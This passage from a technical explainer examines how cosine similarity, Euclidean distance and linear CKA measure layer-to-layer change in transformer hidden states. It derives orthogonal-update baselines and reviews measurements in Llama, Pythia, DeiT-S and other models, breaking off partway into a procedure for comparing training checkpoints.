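A block can also write information that does not affect the current prediction. For example, an early block might record that "Liberty" belongs to the name of a monument, using a direction that the output matrix ignores. A prediction read out immediately after that block would be no better than before, and this update's term in the gradient argument would be zero. A later block could still use this information to raise the score of "New".

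## What cosine similarity and Euclidean distance can show

Researchers often start by comparing hidden states from different depths to find out whether trained blocks refine their input or write something unrelated. These comparisons mostly test whether large changes come before small ones, which is one sense of "coarse to fine". Comparing each hidden state with the final one also roughly tests whether early states approximate it. Both results depend heavily on the measure used, and similarity can be high for reasons unrelated to refinement.

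### Four measures

For two vectors $x$ and $y$, cosine similarity and Euclidean distance are

$$\cos(x,y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}, \qquad d(x,y) = \|x - y\|$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The Euclidean distance between a block's input and its output is the length of its update. Dividing that by the length of the input gives the relative update size, $\|u_l\| / \|h_{l-1}\|$.

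These three measures compare individual vectors. Linear CKA compares two layers over a whole set of inputs. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing layers within a network and between separately trained networks. Put one layer's hidden states for $n$ inputs into the rows of a matrix $X$ and the other layer's into $Y$, and subtract from each column its average. Then

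$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F \, \|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator is the same number one gets by computing the dot product of every pair of inputs in each layer, multiplying the two results for each pair and adding up. CKA is therefore high when the two layers arrange the inputs in the same way relative to each other.

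The measures respond differently when someone transforms the hidden states of one layer, or of both:

| Transformation, applied to every input | Cosine similarity | Euclidean distance | Relative update size | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply one layer by 3 | Same | Changes | Changes | Same |
| Multiply both layers by 3 | Same | Triples | Same | Same |
| Rotate one layer | Changes | Changes | Changes | Same |
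| Rotate both layers alike | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Add a fixed vector to one layer | Changes | Changes | Changes | Same |
| Add the same fixed vector to both layers | Changes | Same | Changes | Same |

If a block rotated every two-dimensional hidden state by 90 degrees, the cosine similarity between its input and output would be 0 for every token, but CKA would be exactly 1. The rotation would usually change the prediction, because later blocks and the output matrix read fixed directions. Such rotations may be rare in practice. *Tracing Representation Progression* (Jiang, Zhou and Zhu, 2024) found that average cosine similarity closely followed CKA in a small vision transformer, and inferred that residual connections leave little rotation between layers.

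CKA changes when one direction is stretched more than another. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, mistakenly describe it as invariant to any invertible linear transformation, which would include such stretching. Kornblith and colleagues chose CKA partly to avoid this invariance. They proved that a measure with this invariance can't distinguish two layers when the hidden states have at least as many dimensions as there are inputs and the inputs' states are linearly independent.

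### When distance stays flat and direction improves

Expanding the square of the Euclidean distance links it to the two lengths and the angle:

$$\|x-y\|^2 = \|x\|^2 + \|y\|^2 - 2\,\|x\|\,\|y\|\cos(x,y)$$

Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams*, apply this to an intermediate hidden state and the final state of the same token. Let $r$ be the length of the intermediate state, $R$ the length of the final one and $c$ the cosine between them. Dividing by $R^2$ gives

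$$\left(\frac{d}{R}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{r}{R}\right)^2 + 1 - 2\,\frac{r}{R}\,c$$

If $r/R = 2c$, the first and last terms cancel and the normalised distance is 1. With $c = 0.1$ and a length ratio of 0.2, the right side is 0.04 + 1 − 0.04. With $c = 0.4$ and a ratio of 0.8, it is 0.64 + 1 − 0.64. The angle to the final state falls from 84 to 66 degrees between these two cases, but the distance stays at 1. If the length ratio had grown to 1 instead of 0.8, the distance would have risen to about 1.10 despite the same fall in angle.

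In the intermediate layers of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, Mudarisov and colleagues found stretches where the distance to the final state was nearly constant while the direction kept getting closer to that of the final state. For each intermediate state, they also counted how many of the final states from 1,023 other contexts were closer to it than its own final state.

A small increase in cosine can rule out most of the 1,023 alternatives. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between randomly chosen directions has a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016. If the alternatives pointed in random directions, about 267 of them would have a cosine above 0.01 with the intermediate state, and on average fewer than one would have a cosine above 0.05. Real final states cluster, so actual counts differ, but a small cosine can still be higher than the cosines of most alternatives.

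Euclidean distance can also shrink with no change of direction, for instance when a hidden state doubles in length towards its final value. In a pre-norm model, this barely affects the input to the next block or the output matrix, since both receive a rescaled copy. Cosine similarity is therefore usually more relevant to questions about the prediction. But length still affects how far later updates can turn the hidden state, so cosine similarity alone gives only part of the explanation.

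### The orthogonal-update baseline

The earlier example, in which equally long updates turned the hidden state less and less, also gives the similarity between any two layers. Leave out the embedding, and let every update have length 1 and be at right angles to all the others. The output of block $l$ then has length $\sqrt{l}$. For a later block $m$, the dot product of $h_l$ and $h_m$ counts only the updates that they share, which gives $l$. So

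$$\cos(h_l, h_m) = \frac{l}{\sqrt{l}\,\sqrt{m}} = \sqrt{\frac{l}{m}}, \qquad d(h_l, h_m) = \sqrt{m-l}$$

For neighbouring blocks in a 32-block model, this gives:

| Block outputs compared | Cosine similarity | Euclidean distance | Relative update size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.71 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 8 and 9 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 31 and 32 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.18 |

High cosine similarity between late layers does not by itself show refinement. Someone looking only at the cosines would infer that this model makes large changes early and fine adjustments late, even though none of its blocks refines anything.

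Rising similarity to the final layer doesn't show that representations are built from coarse to fine either. In the baseline, where every update points in a different direction, the cosine similarity with the final state rises from 0.18 after block 1 to 1 after block 32. Jiang and colleagues prove that this similarity must rise if a trained transformer moves its hidden states along a geodesic, a kind of shortest path. But because the baseline produces the same rise, observing it doesn't support the assumption that hidden states follow a geodesic.

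Real updates differ in length, and the embedding is part of the sum. This is easy to allow for. If everything added after block $l$ is at right angles to $h_l$, the dot product of $h_l$ and $h_m$ is $\|h_l\|^2$, and the cosine is just the ratio of their lengths:

$$\cos(h_l, h_m) = \frac{\|h_l\|}{\|h_m\|}$$

If a hidden state has length 50 after block 20 and 52 after block 21, the baseline is 0.96. A measured cosine above 0.96 means the update points partly along the existing hidden state, and a lower one means it points partly against it. Neither result settles whether the layers are refining the representation, because refinement can include both successive steps in a similar direction and steps back to correct an earlier overshoot.

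Cosine similarity can also be used to compare the updates themselves. Unrelated updates should have a cosine near 0, and the more dimensions they use, the nearer it should typically be. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) found that each layer's updates in a Llama model cluster in roughly 500 to 800 of the 4,096 dimensions. To estimate the chance level, it compared updates from neighbouring layers on different tokens. Their cosines averaged −0.004 with a standard deviation of 0.033, about twice the 0.016 expected for random directions in all 4,096 dimensions. A cosine of −0.1 is therefore about three standard deviations from chance, rather than the more than six expected for random directions.

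### Effective depth

Gahtan and colleagues condense the similarities between all pairs of layers into a single number, the effective depth. They average the CKA between block outputs separately for each distance between blocks, then combine these averages, weighting each distance in proportion to the number of layer pairs that lie that far apart. The weights turn the averages back into a plain sum over all pairs, so the definition amounts to

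$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{L^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\text{CKA}(H_i, H_j)}$$

where $H_i$ holds the outputs of block $i$ for all inputs. Effective depth is one divided by the average similarity in the full table of layers against layers, including each layer with itself. If all layers are identical it is 1, and if no two layers have anything in common it is $L$.

The orthogonal-update baseline has an exact value here too. Gahtan and colleagues assume that all updates have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$ across inputs and that different blocks' updates don't covary. The covariance matrix of $h_l$ is then $l\Sigma$ and that of $h_m$ is $m\Sigma$. The covariance between the two is $l\Sigma$, since they have only the first $l$ updates in common. Putting these into the formula for CKA gives

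$$\text{CKA}(H_l, H_m) = \frac{\|l\Sigma\|_F^2}{\|l\Sigma\|_F\,\|m\Sigma\|_F} = \frac{l}{m}$$

This is the square of the cosine in the simpler version. For a given $m$, the values $l/m$ for all earlier blocks add up to $(m-1)/2$. Summing this over every $m$, doubling it because each pair appears twice in the table, and adding $L$ for the diagonal gives $L(L+1)/2$. Therefore

$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{L^2}{L(L+1)/2} = \frac{2L}{L+1}$$

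In a 32-block model, entirely different updates would give an effective depth of 1.94, and this reference value stays below 2 however deep the model is. The name "effective depth" can therefore mislead, since a value of 1.5 in such a model doesn't mean that 30 blocks are idle. The gap between a model's value and the reference is the informative quantity, and fifteen of the sixteen language models that Gahtan and colleagues tested fell below the reference. Because trained models have unequal updates and keep their embedding in the sum, the researchers also calculated references that use each model's measured update sizes, its initial state and the average similarity between its updates.

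The reference value has to be calculated for the similarity measure being used. If cosine similarity replaced CKA in the same formula, the 32 orthogonal updates would give an effective depth of about 1.46.

The number of inputs also matters. Gahtan and colleagues generated 32 layers of independent random states, which should have an effective depth of 32. With 10,000 inputs and 1,024 dimensions, they got about 8.3, because linear CKA between unrelated random matrices isn't zero in a finite sample. For $n$ inputs and $d$ dimensions it is about $d/(n+d)$, which is 0.093 here. With 1,000 inputs and 4,096 dimensions it would be 0.80, so two unrelated layers would appear very similar.

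Using more inputs reduces this bias but takes more computation. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA between vision models stabilized at about 10,000 images. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) describes a corrected estimator that sets the diagonal of each table of dot products to zero, which removes the comparison of each input with itself. This estimator can be computed in small batches, so the hidden states don't all have to be in memory at once.

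### Distortions and their remedies

Hidden states in a trained transformer often share a large common component, which raises the cosine between them. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but after subtracting their mean, (10, 0), they point in opposite directions. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.996 between two random sentences in GPT-2. A component that persists from layer to layer inflates the similarity between layers in the same way. Jiang and colleagues subtract each layer's mean before computing cosines, and CKA includes this step. But the subtraction also removes each block's average update. A block that added the same vector to every hidden state would appear to do nothing, although later blocks could respond to the change.

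Even after the mean is subtracted, a few dimensions can dominate the cosine if they vary far more than the rest. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) split the cosine into one term per dimension, $x_i y_i / (\|x\|\,\|y\|)$, and found that one to five dimensions often dominated the total in four older language models. In the last layer of XLNet, one dimension averaged 180, while the other 767 averaged close to zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. If a block kept the large entry and replaced the other 767 with unrelated values of the same size, the cosine between its input and output would still be about 0.986.

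The dimensions that dominate cosine similarity are not necessarily important to the model. When Timkey and van Schijndel set them to zero in the late layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the predictions barely changed.

CKA has a similar weakness, because it gives most weight to the directions in which the inputs vary most. Suppose a layer has two independent directions of variation, with variances of 10 and 1. If the next layer keeps the larger one and replaces the smaller one with an unrelated one of the same variance, CKA is 100/101, or about 0.99.

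The usual remedy is to standardise each dimension by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. In Timkey and van Schijndel's tests against human judgments of word similarity, this worked better than the alternatives. Removing the directions of greatest variance generally helped too, but it left the final layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa poorly matched to human judgments. Replacing the numbers in each vector with their ranks helped in every layer, though often by less.

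Each remedy discards some information. Standardising removes differences in scale between dimensions, so a dimension that holds only noise gets the same weight as one the model relies on. If each layer has its own scaling factors, the difference between standardised states from two layers is no longer the update between them. Removing the largest directions can delete useful information. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* found that removing them raised the average score of cosine similarity from 0.32 to 0.42 for text encoders with a few dominant directions, but slightly lowered it for encoders whose representations were already well spread.

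The first token of a text causes a larger distortion. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, report that its hidden state can grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in the middle layers. They prove that one such vector dominates any matrix of token states that contains it. If it is 1,000 times as long as each of 500 other tokens' vectors, at least 99.95% of the total squared length lies along a single direction, so the middle layers seem to compress the whole text into very few dimensions. When the researchers removed the MLP contribution that creates this vector in Llama 3 8B, the apparent compression disappeared.

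*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that these very large values appear abruptly in one layer and then keep a stable direction. A token with these values therefore changes enormously once, then shows near-perfect similarity from one layer to the next for many layers. A single token of this kind, often the marker for the start of the text, could make an average that gives long vectors more weight look coarse to fine.

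Researchers can leave this token out or scale every token's state to length 1 before combining them. The choice can reverse a result. For example, scaling changed the effective depth that Gahtan and colleagues measured for Gemma-3-12B from 17% above the reference to 34% below it. But leaving the token out ignores a vector that strongly affects how the other tokens use attention, and scaling removes real differences in length.

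Many studies average the hidden states of all tokens in a text and compare the averages. Mitra and Kumar show why this raises similarity. Suppose that each hidden state is a shared vector $\mu$ plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ dimensions. For two unrelated texts of $n$ tokens each, the expected cosine between their averages is about

$$\frac{1}{1 + \sigma^2 d / (n\|\mu\|^2)}$$

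Averaging over more tokens reduces the noise but leaves the shared vector $\mu$ unchanged. In the paper's simulation, $\mu$ has length 10, and the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma = 1$ in each of $d = 4{,}096$ dimensions. The cosine similarity is 0.02 for single tokens, 0.71 for texts of 100 tokens and 0.92 for texts of 500, although the texts share only $\mu$. In four models trained on program code, the ratio of text lengths alone explained 52% to 75% of the variation in how similar Python appeared to other programming languages.

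Mitra and Kumar compared different texts, which can differ in length. Comparing two layers on the same text avoids that mismatch, but averaging over tokens still hides changes. If a block adds (0, 1) to one token's vector and (0, −1) to another's, the average stays the same.

The alternative is to compute a cosine for each token and average them, as *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) does. A first token with a very large hidden state then counts no more than any other token. But commas also count as much as the words that decide an answer, and the average can hide large changes in a few tokens when hundreds of others change less. A high average is weak evidence of a block's importance or unimportance anyway, because Hinostroza and colleagues prove that a block can barely change the direction of the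 hidden state and still be essential.

Results also depend on whether the researcher takes hidden states before or after normalisation. If normalisation gives every state the same length $R$, the distance formula reduces to $(d/R)^2 = 2 - 2c$, so either measure can be calculated from the other. The plateau in the earlier example then disappears, and distance falls from $1.34R$ to $1.10R$ as the cosine rises from 0.1 to 0.4. But normalisation layers usually also multiply each dimension by a learned weight, which changes angles. With weights of 0.1 and 1, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) become (1, 1) and (1, −1), and their cosine drops from 0.98 to 0.

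States after normalisation are closer to the input to the next computation, but they are no longer sums of the blocks' updates, so subtracting one from another doesn't give the update between them. Mudarisov and colleagues take all states before the final normalisation. Some software returns the last layer's states after normalisation and all earlier ones before it, which can create a sudden change at the last layer that no block caused.

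### What a sound measurement reports

A figure such as "neighbouring layers have a similarity of 0.98" means little by itself. Readers need to know whether the researcher compared block outputs or updates, and whether they were taken before or after normalisation. They also need to know which tokens were included, whether the first token was one of them, and whether the researcher averaged over tokens before or after the comparison. If the researcher subtracted a mean, rescaled dimensions or removed directions, the report should give the results with and without that step side by side. For CKA, it should also give the number of inputs and dimensions.

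The most useful number to add to a reported similarity is the value that unrelated updates would have given. Suppose the average per-token cosine between the outputs of blocks 20 and 21, measured before normalisation and without the first token, is 0.98, and orthogonal updates with the measured lengths would give 0.96. Then most of the similarity comes from accumulation, and the difference between 0.96 and 0.98 is left to explain.

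## Layer-to-layer change measured in trained models

In the orthogonal-update baseline, each block rotates the hidden state less than the previous block does, even though no block refines anything. Trained models often behave differently. Some make large changes throughout their first half and small ones in the second, others change evenly through nearly all blocks, and many make a large change at the very end. These measurements test "coarse to fine" in the sense of large changes before small ones.

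### One vision transformer, two datasets

Jiang and colleagues trained a small vision transformer, DeiT-S, from scratch separately on CIFAR-10 (60,000 images in 10 classes) and ImageNet (1.2 million images in 1,000 classes). DeiT-S has 12 blocks and classifies an image from the hidden state of one special token. They computed the cosine similarity between this token's states at every pair of depths, then averaged the results over images.

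On CIFAR-10, the first blocks changed the state heavily, while the later blocks changed it so little that their outputs were all highly similar. On ImageNet, similarity fell quickly with the distance between layers at every depth, so the late blocks were still changing the state. How much the state changes at each depth therefore depends on the training data as well as the architecture. The datasets differ in both size and number of classes, so the comparison can't show which difference matters.

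The CIFAR-10 plateau is weak evidence of refinement, because twelve orthogonal updates of equal length would produce a similar pattern, with the cosine between neighbouring outputs rising from 0.71 to 0.96. The ImageNet profile is harder to explain by accumulation alone. Late blocks can keep changing the direction of a state that already contains many updates only if their own updates are longer than the early ones or cancel part of that state.

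Jiang and colleagues suggest that the blocks on the plateau are redundant. But when they applied the final classifier to each layer of a 12-block CIFAR-10 model, training accuracy kept rising up to the last layer, so small changes in direction can still matter to the prediction.

Small changes between adjacent layers can also add up to a large total change. For most ImageNet images, states at adjacent layers had high cosine similarity, but states far apart in depth were almost at right angles. If each of eleven steps multiplied the cosine by 0.85, the first and last outputs would have a cosine of 0.17. *Write Back the Δ* (2026) reports the same pattern in language models. Feeding the change between two depths back into the model improved its predictions more than feeding back the whole deeper state.

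The geodesic assumption behind Jiang and colleagues' theorem about rising similarity comes from earlier work. This work argued that weight decay leads residual networks to learn the cheapest way to move the distribution of inputs to the distribution of outputs. If a trained transformer does this too, each hidden state moves along a straight line in equal steps:

$$h_l = \left(1 - \tfrac{l}{L}\right) h_0 + \tfrac{l}{L}\, h_L$$

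The share of $h_L$ in this mixture grows with every block, so the angle to the final state shrinks. The assumption can also be tested, because it implies that every update equals $(h_L - h_0)/L$, so all of a token's updates should have the same length and direction. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may not follow the geodesic exactly, and a few images had negative cosines between distant layers.

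They also tested whether residual connections explain why cosine similarity and CKA agreed in DeiT-S, by training two 9-layer attention-free networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. In the network with residual connections, CKA with the last layer followed the accuracy that the final classifier reached at each depth. In the network without them, CKA could be high where accuracy and cosine similarity were low, as one would expect if layers rotated the representation. This supports the idea that residual connections keep successive layers in the same coordinates, at least in a small network, but layers that share coordinates don't necessarily refine each other's results.

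### A drop halfway through Llama

Csordás and colleagues measured the size of the updates to the hidden state in Llama 3.1 70B, an 80-block language model, as it processed ten maths word problems. The hidden state grew rapidly with depth, while the updates grew more slowly. Relative to the hidden state, the updates stayed roughly level in size through the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again in the last few blocks. The drop was largest for updates from attention.

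If every block added an orthogonal update of equal size, relative update size would halve between block 10 and block 40. Relative update size stayed level through the first half of the model, so updates there grew in proportion to the state. In the second half, updates didn't grow in proportion and relative update size fell, a feature of the trained model that the equal-update baseline doesn't predict.

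Csordás and colleagues also measured the cosine between each update and the hidden state it is added to. They interpret a cosine near zero as writing a new feature, a negative cosine as erasing existing features, and a positive one as strengthening them. The cosine was near zero in the first block and mostly positive in the next few. It was then mostly negative until near the middle of the model, where it turned positive and the relative update size dropped. Under this interpretation, the model writes and erases features in the first half of its layers and strengthens the remaining ones in the second half.

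These labels describe only part of each update. If the cosine is −0.2, 96% of the update's squared length is at right angles to the hidden state, so a block that seems to erase features may mostly be writing new ones. Csordás and colleagues point out that the measure misses new features if the block also erases or strengthens others. The "strengthening" label can also mislead in a pre-norm model, where the next block receives only the direction of the state, so a block has to change that direction to strengthen one feature relative to the others.

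The size profile doesn't hold for every model. Llama 3.1 8B and 405B resembled the 70B model, but in the Qwen 3 models the later blocks' contributions shrank less, especially in the 14B version. In Qwen 3 32B, the early blocks contributed less than the late ones, the opposite of making large changes first. The cosines, however, followed a similar pattern in all the models. A model can therefore switch from erasing to strengthening without its updates getting relatively smaller.

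### Even turning in Pythia

The Pythia language models show a third profile. Liu and colleagues measured the angle between hidden states at neighbouring layers, using about 2 million tokens of web text. In Pythia-410M, which has 24 blocks, the first and last blocks turned the state by close to 90 degrees. The 22 blocks in between turned it by much smaller angles of similar size.

To check whether this average combined different kinds of token, Liu and colleagues treated each token's 24 angles as one vector and found two clusters. One held 99.6% of tokens and lay near an idealised path that turns by 0.45 radians (about 26 degrees) in every middle block. The other 0.4% lay near a path that stops turning after the seventh block.

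The tokens that Liu and colleagues checked in the small cluster were the first tokens of documents. These often have extremely long hidden-state vectors, whose direction later updates can barely change. They may therefore stop changing early even if the model has not finished processing them, so the cluster is not clear evidence for composition, which predicts that simple inputs stop changing early.

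Liu and colleagues also found that the length of the hidden state changed little through the middle layers. To turn the state by 26 degrees without changing its length, an update must be about 0.45 times as long as the state and point partly against it, with a cosine of −0.22. Typical middle blocks in Pythia therefore seem to remove some of the existing state as they write to it, much like the blocks in the first half of Llama.

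Turning by similar amounts at each layer also conflicts with the geodesic assumption. The 22 middle turns add up to about 567 degrees, but a state moving along a straight line can turn by at most 180 degrees in total. Neighbouring updates were only weakly correlated, whereas the assumption requires them to be identical. *Transformer Dynamics* also found a curved path in Llama 3.1 8B after reducing the hidden states to a few dimensions. None of these tests used DeiT-S, so they don't rule out a geodesic in that model.

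Across Pythia models of different depths, the average angle in the middle layers was roughly inversely proportional to the number of blocks, while the first and last angles stayed large. A model with twice as many blocks thus turned the state about half as far in each middle block, whereas doubling the depth in the orthogonal-update baseline would reduce the average angle by a factor of only about 1.4. Deeper Pythia models are usually wider too, so depth may not be the only cause. Still, the result suggests that extra blocks divide similar work into smaller steps instead of adding higher levels of abstraction at the end.

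### Why Liu and colleagues favour averaging

Smaller angles in deeper models fit both smooth steps and averaging. To separate the two, Liu and colleagues examined how the loss depends on depth. They fitted this formula to 203 results from the Chinchilla language models:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{c_m}{m^{\alpha_m}} + \frac{c_L}{L^{\alpha_L}} + \frac{c_D}{D^{\alpha_D}} + \text{loss}_0$$

Here $m$ is the length of the hidden state, $L$ is the number of blocks, $D$ is the amount of training data and $\text{loss}_0$ is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The fitted depth exponent $\alpha_L$ was 1.2 ± 0.3. An exponent of 1 means that doubling the depth halves the part of the loss due to limited depth.

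Under averaging, the exponent should be 1, because the blocks' independent errors give a total error proportional to $1/\sqrt{L}$, and near its minimum the loss grows with the square of the error. For smooth steps, the error comes from replacing a curve with short straight pieces. Each piece has an error proportional to $1/L^2$, so if these errors are independent, their total is proportional to $1/L^{3/2}$ and the loss falls as $1/L^3$.

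Liu and colleagues checked this reasoning with small residual networks that had no attention. They trained "students" with 6 to 48 blocks to match the outputs of a 128-block "teacher". When all the teacher's blocks shared the same weights, its hidden states followed a smooth path, and well-trained students had a depth exponent near 3. When each block had its own random weights, the teacher's path resembled a random walk, and the students' exponent stayed near 1. Like Pythia, the students of the random-walk teacher turned the hidden state evenly, by angles that shrank in proportion to $1/L$, and their neighbouring updates were nearly at right angles.

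Smooth steps could also produce an exponent near 1 in the experiments when the smooth teacher gave nearly all the probability to a few outputs, which made learning slow. The exponent rose as training continued, so Liu and colleagues attributed the low values to unfinished training. Language models' next-word predictions are often just as concentrated, and their training may end before this effect disappears. The exponent alone is therefore weak evidence against smooth steps. The weak correlation between neighbouring updates is stronger evidence, because neighbouring updates must be similar on a smooth path.

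Liu and colleagues excluded the 40 results with the highest losses from the fit, and chose this number by checking how it affected the uncertainty of the depth exponent. Counting only the middle blocks, $L - 2$ in place of $L$, gave an exponent of 1.1 ± 0.2, slightly closer to the prediction. Repeatedly resampling the data gave an average of 1.01 with a standard deviation of 0.02, so two ways of estimating the uncertainty differ by more than a factor of ten.

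The measurements count against a strict form of composition, in which each block adds its own level of abstraction and simple inputs finish early. They don't exclude all composition, because updates would also be weakly correlated and the state would keep changing direction if every block wrote a new feature for every token. Liu and colleagues allow that blocks may form groups that do different jobs, with averaging within each group. They also say that they can't rigorously exclude other mechanisms with the same effects.

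### Self-similarity in sixteen language models

Gahtan and colleagues applied their effective depth measure to sixteen language models. They ran 10,000 passages of web text through each one, averaged the hidden states over tokens and compared the layers by CKA. Fifteen models were more self-similar than the orthogonal-update reference:

| Models | Blocks | Effective depth | Difference from reference |
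|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 (five sizes) | 24–64 | 1.08–1.34 | 32–44% below |
| OLMo-2 (three sizes) | 16–40 | 1.12–1.18 | 40–41% below |
| Pythia (five sizes) | 6–24 | 1.23–1.46 | 23–28% below |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 1.47 | 24% below |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 1.54 | 21% below |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 2.30 | 18% above |

Models in the same family had similar results despite large differences in size, so the design and training they share seem to matter more than parameter count.

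Gemma-3-12B was the only one of the sixteen models above its reference, though Gemma-3-27B, which the researchers tested separately, was also 8% above its reference. Scaling every token's state to length 1 put all sixteen models below the reference, as did removing the direction of greatest variation from each layer. Using only the second token of each passage put fifteen models below the reference and the 6-block Pythia-70M about 6% above it.

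The same treatment can also make a model more self-similar. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token's hidden state was about 310 times as long as those of other tokens at layer 2. Using only the second token moved the model from 24% below the reference to 41% below it.

The researchers then asked why the models are more self-similar than the reference. They first replaced the reference's equal updates with each model's measured update sizes and added the model's initial state, but all sixteen models' values were still below the reference. When they also included the measured similarity between updates, the reference fell below every model's actual value. Similar updates can therefore account for the gap, and the hidden states are more varied than update sizes and average similarities alone would suggest.

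Updates can be similar, and effective depth can fall below the reference, without any learned refinement. Gahtan and colleagues also measured untrained models with random weights and found effective depths in the same low range. An untrained Llama-3.1-8B had an effective depth of about 1.1. Training made Llama's states more varied, but it made those of the smaller Qwen3.5 models more similar.

The average size of updates also stays close to what accumulation predicts. As a fraction of the new hidden state's length, the average update was 0.54 in a 12-block Pythia model, 0.29 in the 40-block OLMo-2-13B and 0.18 in the 64-block Qwen3.5-27B. If the updates were equal in size and orthogonal, these averages would be 0.47, 0.28 and 0.23. The averages can hide very different patterns across a model's blocks, such as Llama's drop in the middle.

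### When the measure changes the answer

Studies disagree partly because they use different measures. *Transformer Dynamics* found that in Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine between successive states rose with depth, but the distance between them also increased, most steeply in the last third. Changes therefore get smaller with depth when measured by cosine and larger when measured by distance. Both results are correct because the hidden state vector gets longer with depth. If its length grows from 10 to 100 while updates grow from 5 to 20, the updates become four times as long, but their relative size falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

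Replacing CKA with cosine similarity can reverse the comparison with the baseline. Gahtan and colleagues made this replacement for seven models, using a different set of texts, to check whether the models' general ordering stayed the same. OLMo-2-7B's effective depth rose from about 1.2 to 1.7, while the baseline for 32 blocks fell from 1.94 to about 1.46, so the model went from well below its baseline to 18% above it. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B also ended up above their baselines, by about 12% and 3%, while Qwen3.5-9B stayed below. The finding that language models are more self-similar than accumulation predicts is therefore less secure than the agreement among fifteen models suggests.

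The choice of measure also explains why two findings about updates seem to conflict. Liu and colleagues found weak correlations between neighbouring updates, whereas Gahtan and colleagues found an average CKA of 0.60 to 0.85 between them in six models, including one from the Pythia family. Rotation doesn't affect CKA, so it can be high even when neighbouring blocks write in different directions, as long as they separate the texts in the same way. Averaging over tokens can also raise CKA, since it keeps what a passage's tokens share and removes much of what distinguishes them.

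Trained models also differ when the measure is the same. Relative update size drops halfway through Llama 3.1 70B but not in Qwen 3 32B, and DeiT-S has a plateau after training on CIFAR-10 but not after training on ImageNet. These differences show that neither residual addition nor the transformer design fixes a single profile of change across layers.

### Large changes in the last layers

In many models, the early layers change the hidden state more than later ones do, but the changes grow again in the final layers. Relative update size rises in the last few blocks of Llama 3.1 70B, and the last block of Pythia-410M rotates the hidden state almost as much as the first block does.

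Part of the large final turn in Pythia may come from the Hugging Face library, which Liu and colleagues used. The library usually applies the final normalisation to the last hidden state it returns but not to the others. The normalisation can't explain the rise in Llama, because Csordás and colleagues measured what each block adds, and the rise covers several blocks.

*Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* found a similar contrast between the middle layers and the ends in seven Qwen2.5 and Llama models. It fitted a single linear map to predict each layer's hidden state from the previous one. In the 36-block Qwen2.5-3B, the map explained about 99% of the variance in most middle layers, 73% at the last step and none at the first. It did well in the middle largely because the hidden state changes little there. On five of the test subjects, the map's average error was 19% of the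 length of the state, compared with 24.5% for predicting no change. Because the map was fitted mostly to middle layers, it would also do badly at the ends if the changes there were simple but different.

The last layers may change the state so much because the output matrix needs information in a particular form, and they may also adjust the model's confidence. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) tested models from several families on puzzles about family relationships. In almost all of the models, the total probability of the possible answers, such as "aunt" or "nephew", peaked earlier and then fell in the final layers. The researchers suggest that these layers restructure the probabilities, perhaps to make the model less overconfident.

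Not every model ends with a large change. Liu and colleagues found that the last block of the OPT language models didn't turn the hidden state by a large angle on average. They suggest that OPT spreads this final operation over its last few blocks.

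## Layer similarity measured during training

Checkpoints, copies of a model saved at intervals during training, can help show whether training produced the model's pattern of changes across layers or whether the pattern was there from the start. Measurements of the finished model alone can't show this. Comparing checkpoints mostly tests whether early blocks change the representation more than late blocks do. If training teaches late blocks to refine what early blocks have formed, their changes should shrink relative to those of early blocks as training goes on.

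### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

Write $h_l^{(t)}$ for the output of block $l$ at checkpoint $t$, for one token of a fixed input. A claim that "layers grow more similar during training" could refer to any of these comparisons:

| Comparison | Hidden states compared | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Block against block | $h_l^{(t)}$ and $h_m^{(t)}$ | How alike two depths are at one moment in training |
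| Checkpoint against checkpoint | $h_l^{(t)}$ and $h_l^{(t')}$ | Whether one depth has stopped changing |
| Input against output | $h_{l-1}^{(t)}$ and $h_l^{(t)}$, for successive $t$ | Whether a block changes its input more or less than it used to |

Comparing a block's input with its output measures similarity only between neighbouring blocks, because each block's input is the previous block's output. A 32-block model has 31 neighbouring pairs and 465 other pairs, so an average over all pairs mostly reflects blocks that are further apart. That average can fall while neighbouring blocks grow more alike.

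Comparing one block across checkpoints doesn't test refinement alone, because a block that settles early in training may still build an entirely new representation instead of refining its input. Cosine similarity is also less reliable across checkpoints than within one. Training could rotate the whole hidden space and adjust all the weights to match, leaving every prediction unchanged. This would lower the cosine between checkpoints but wouldn't affect the cosines between blocks within each checkpoint, or CKA.

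### A procedure using both measures

The following steps track direction and distance together:

1. Choose a few thousand texts or images from outside the training data and use the same ones at every checkpoint.
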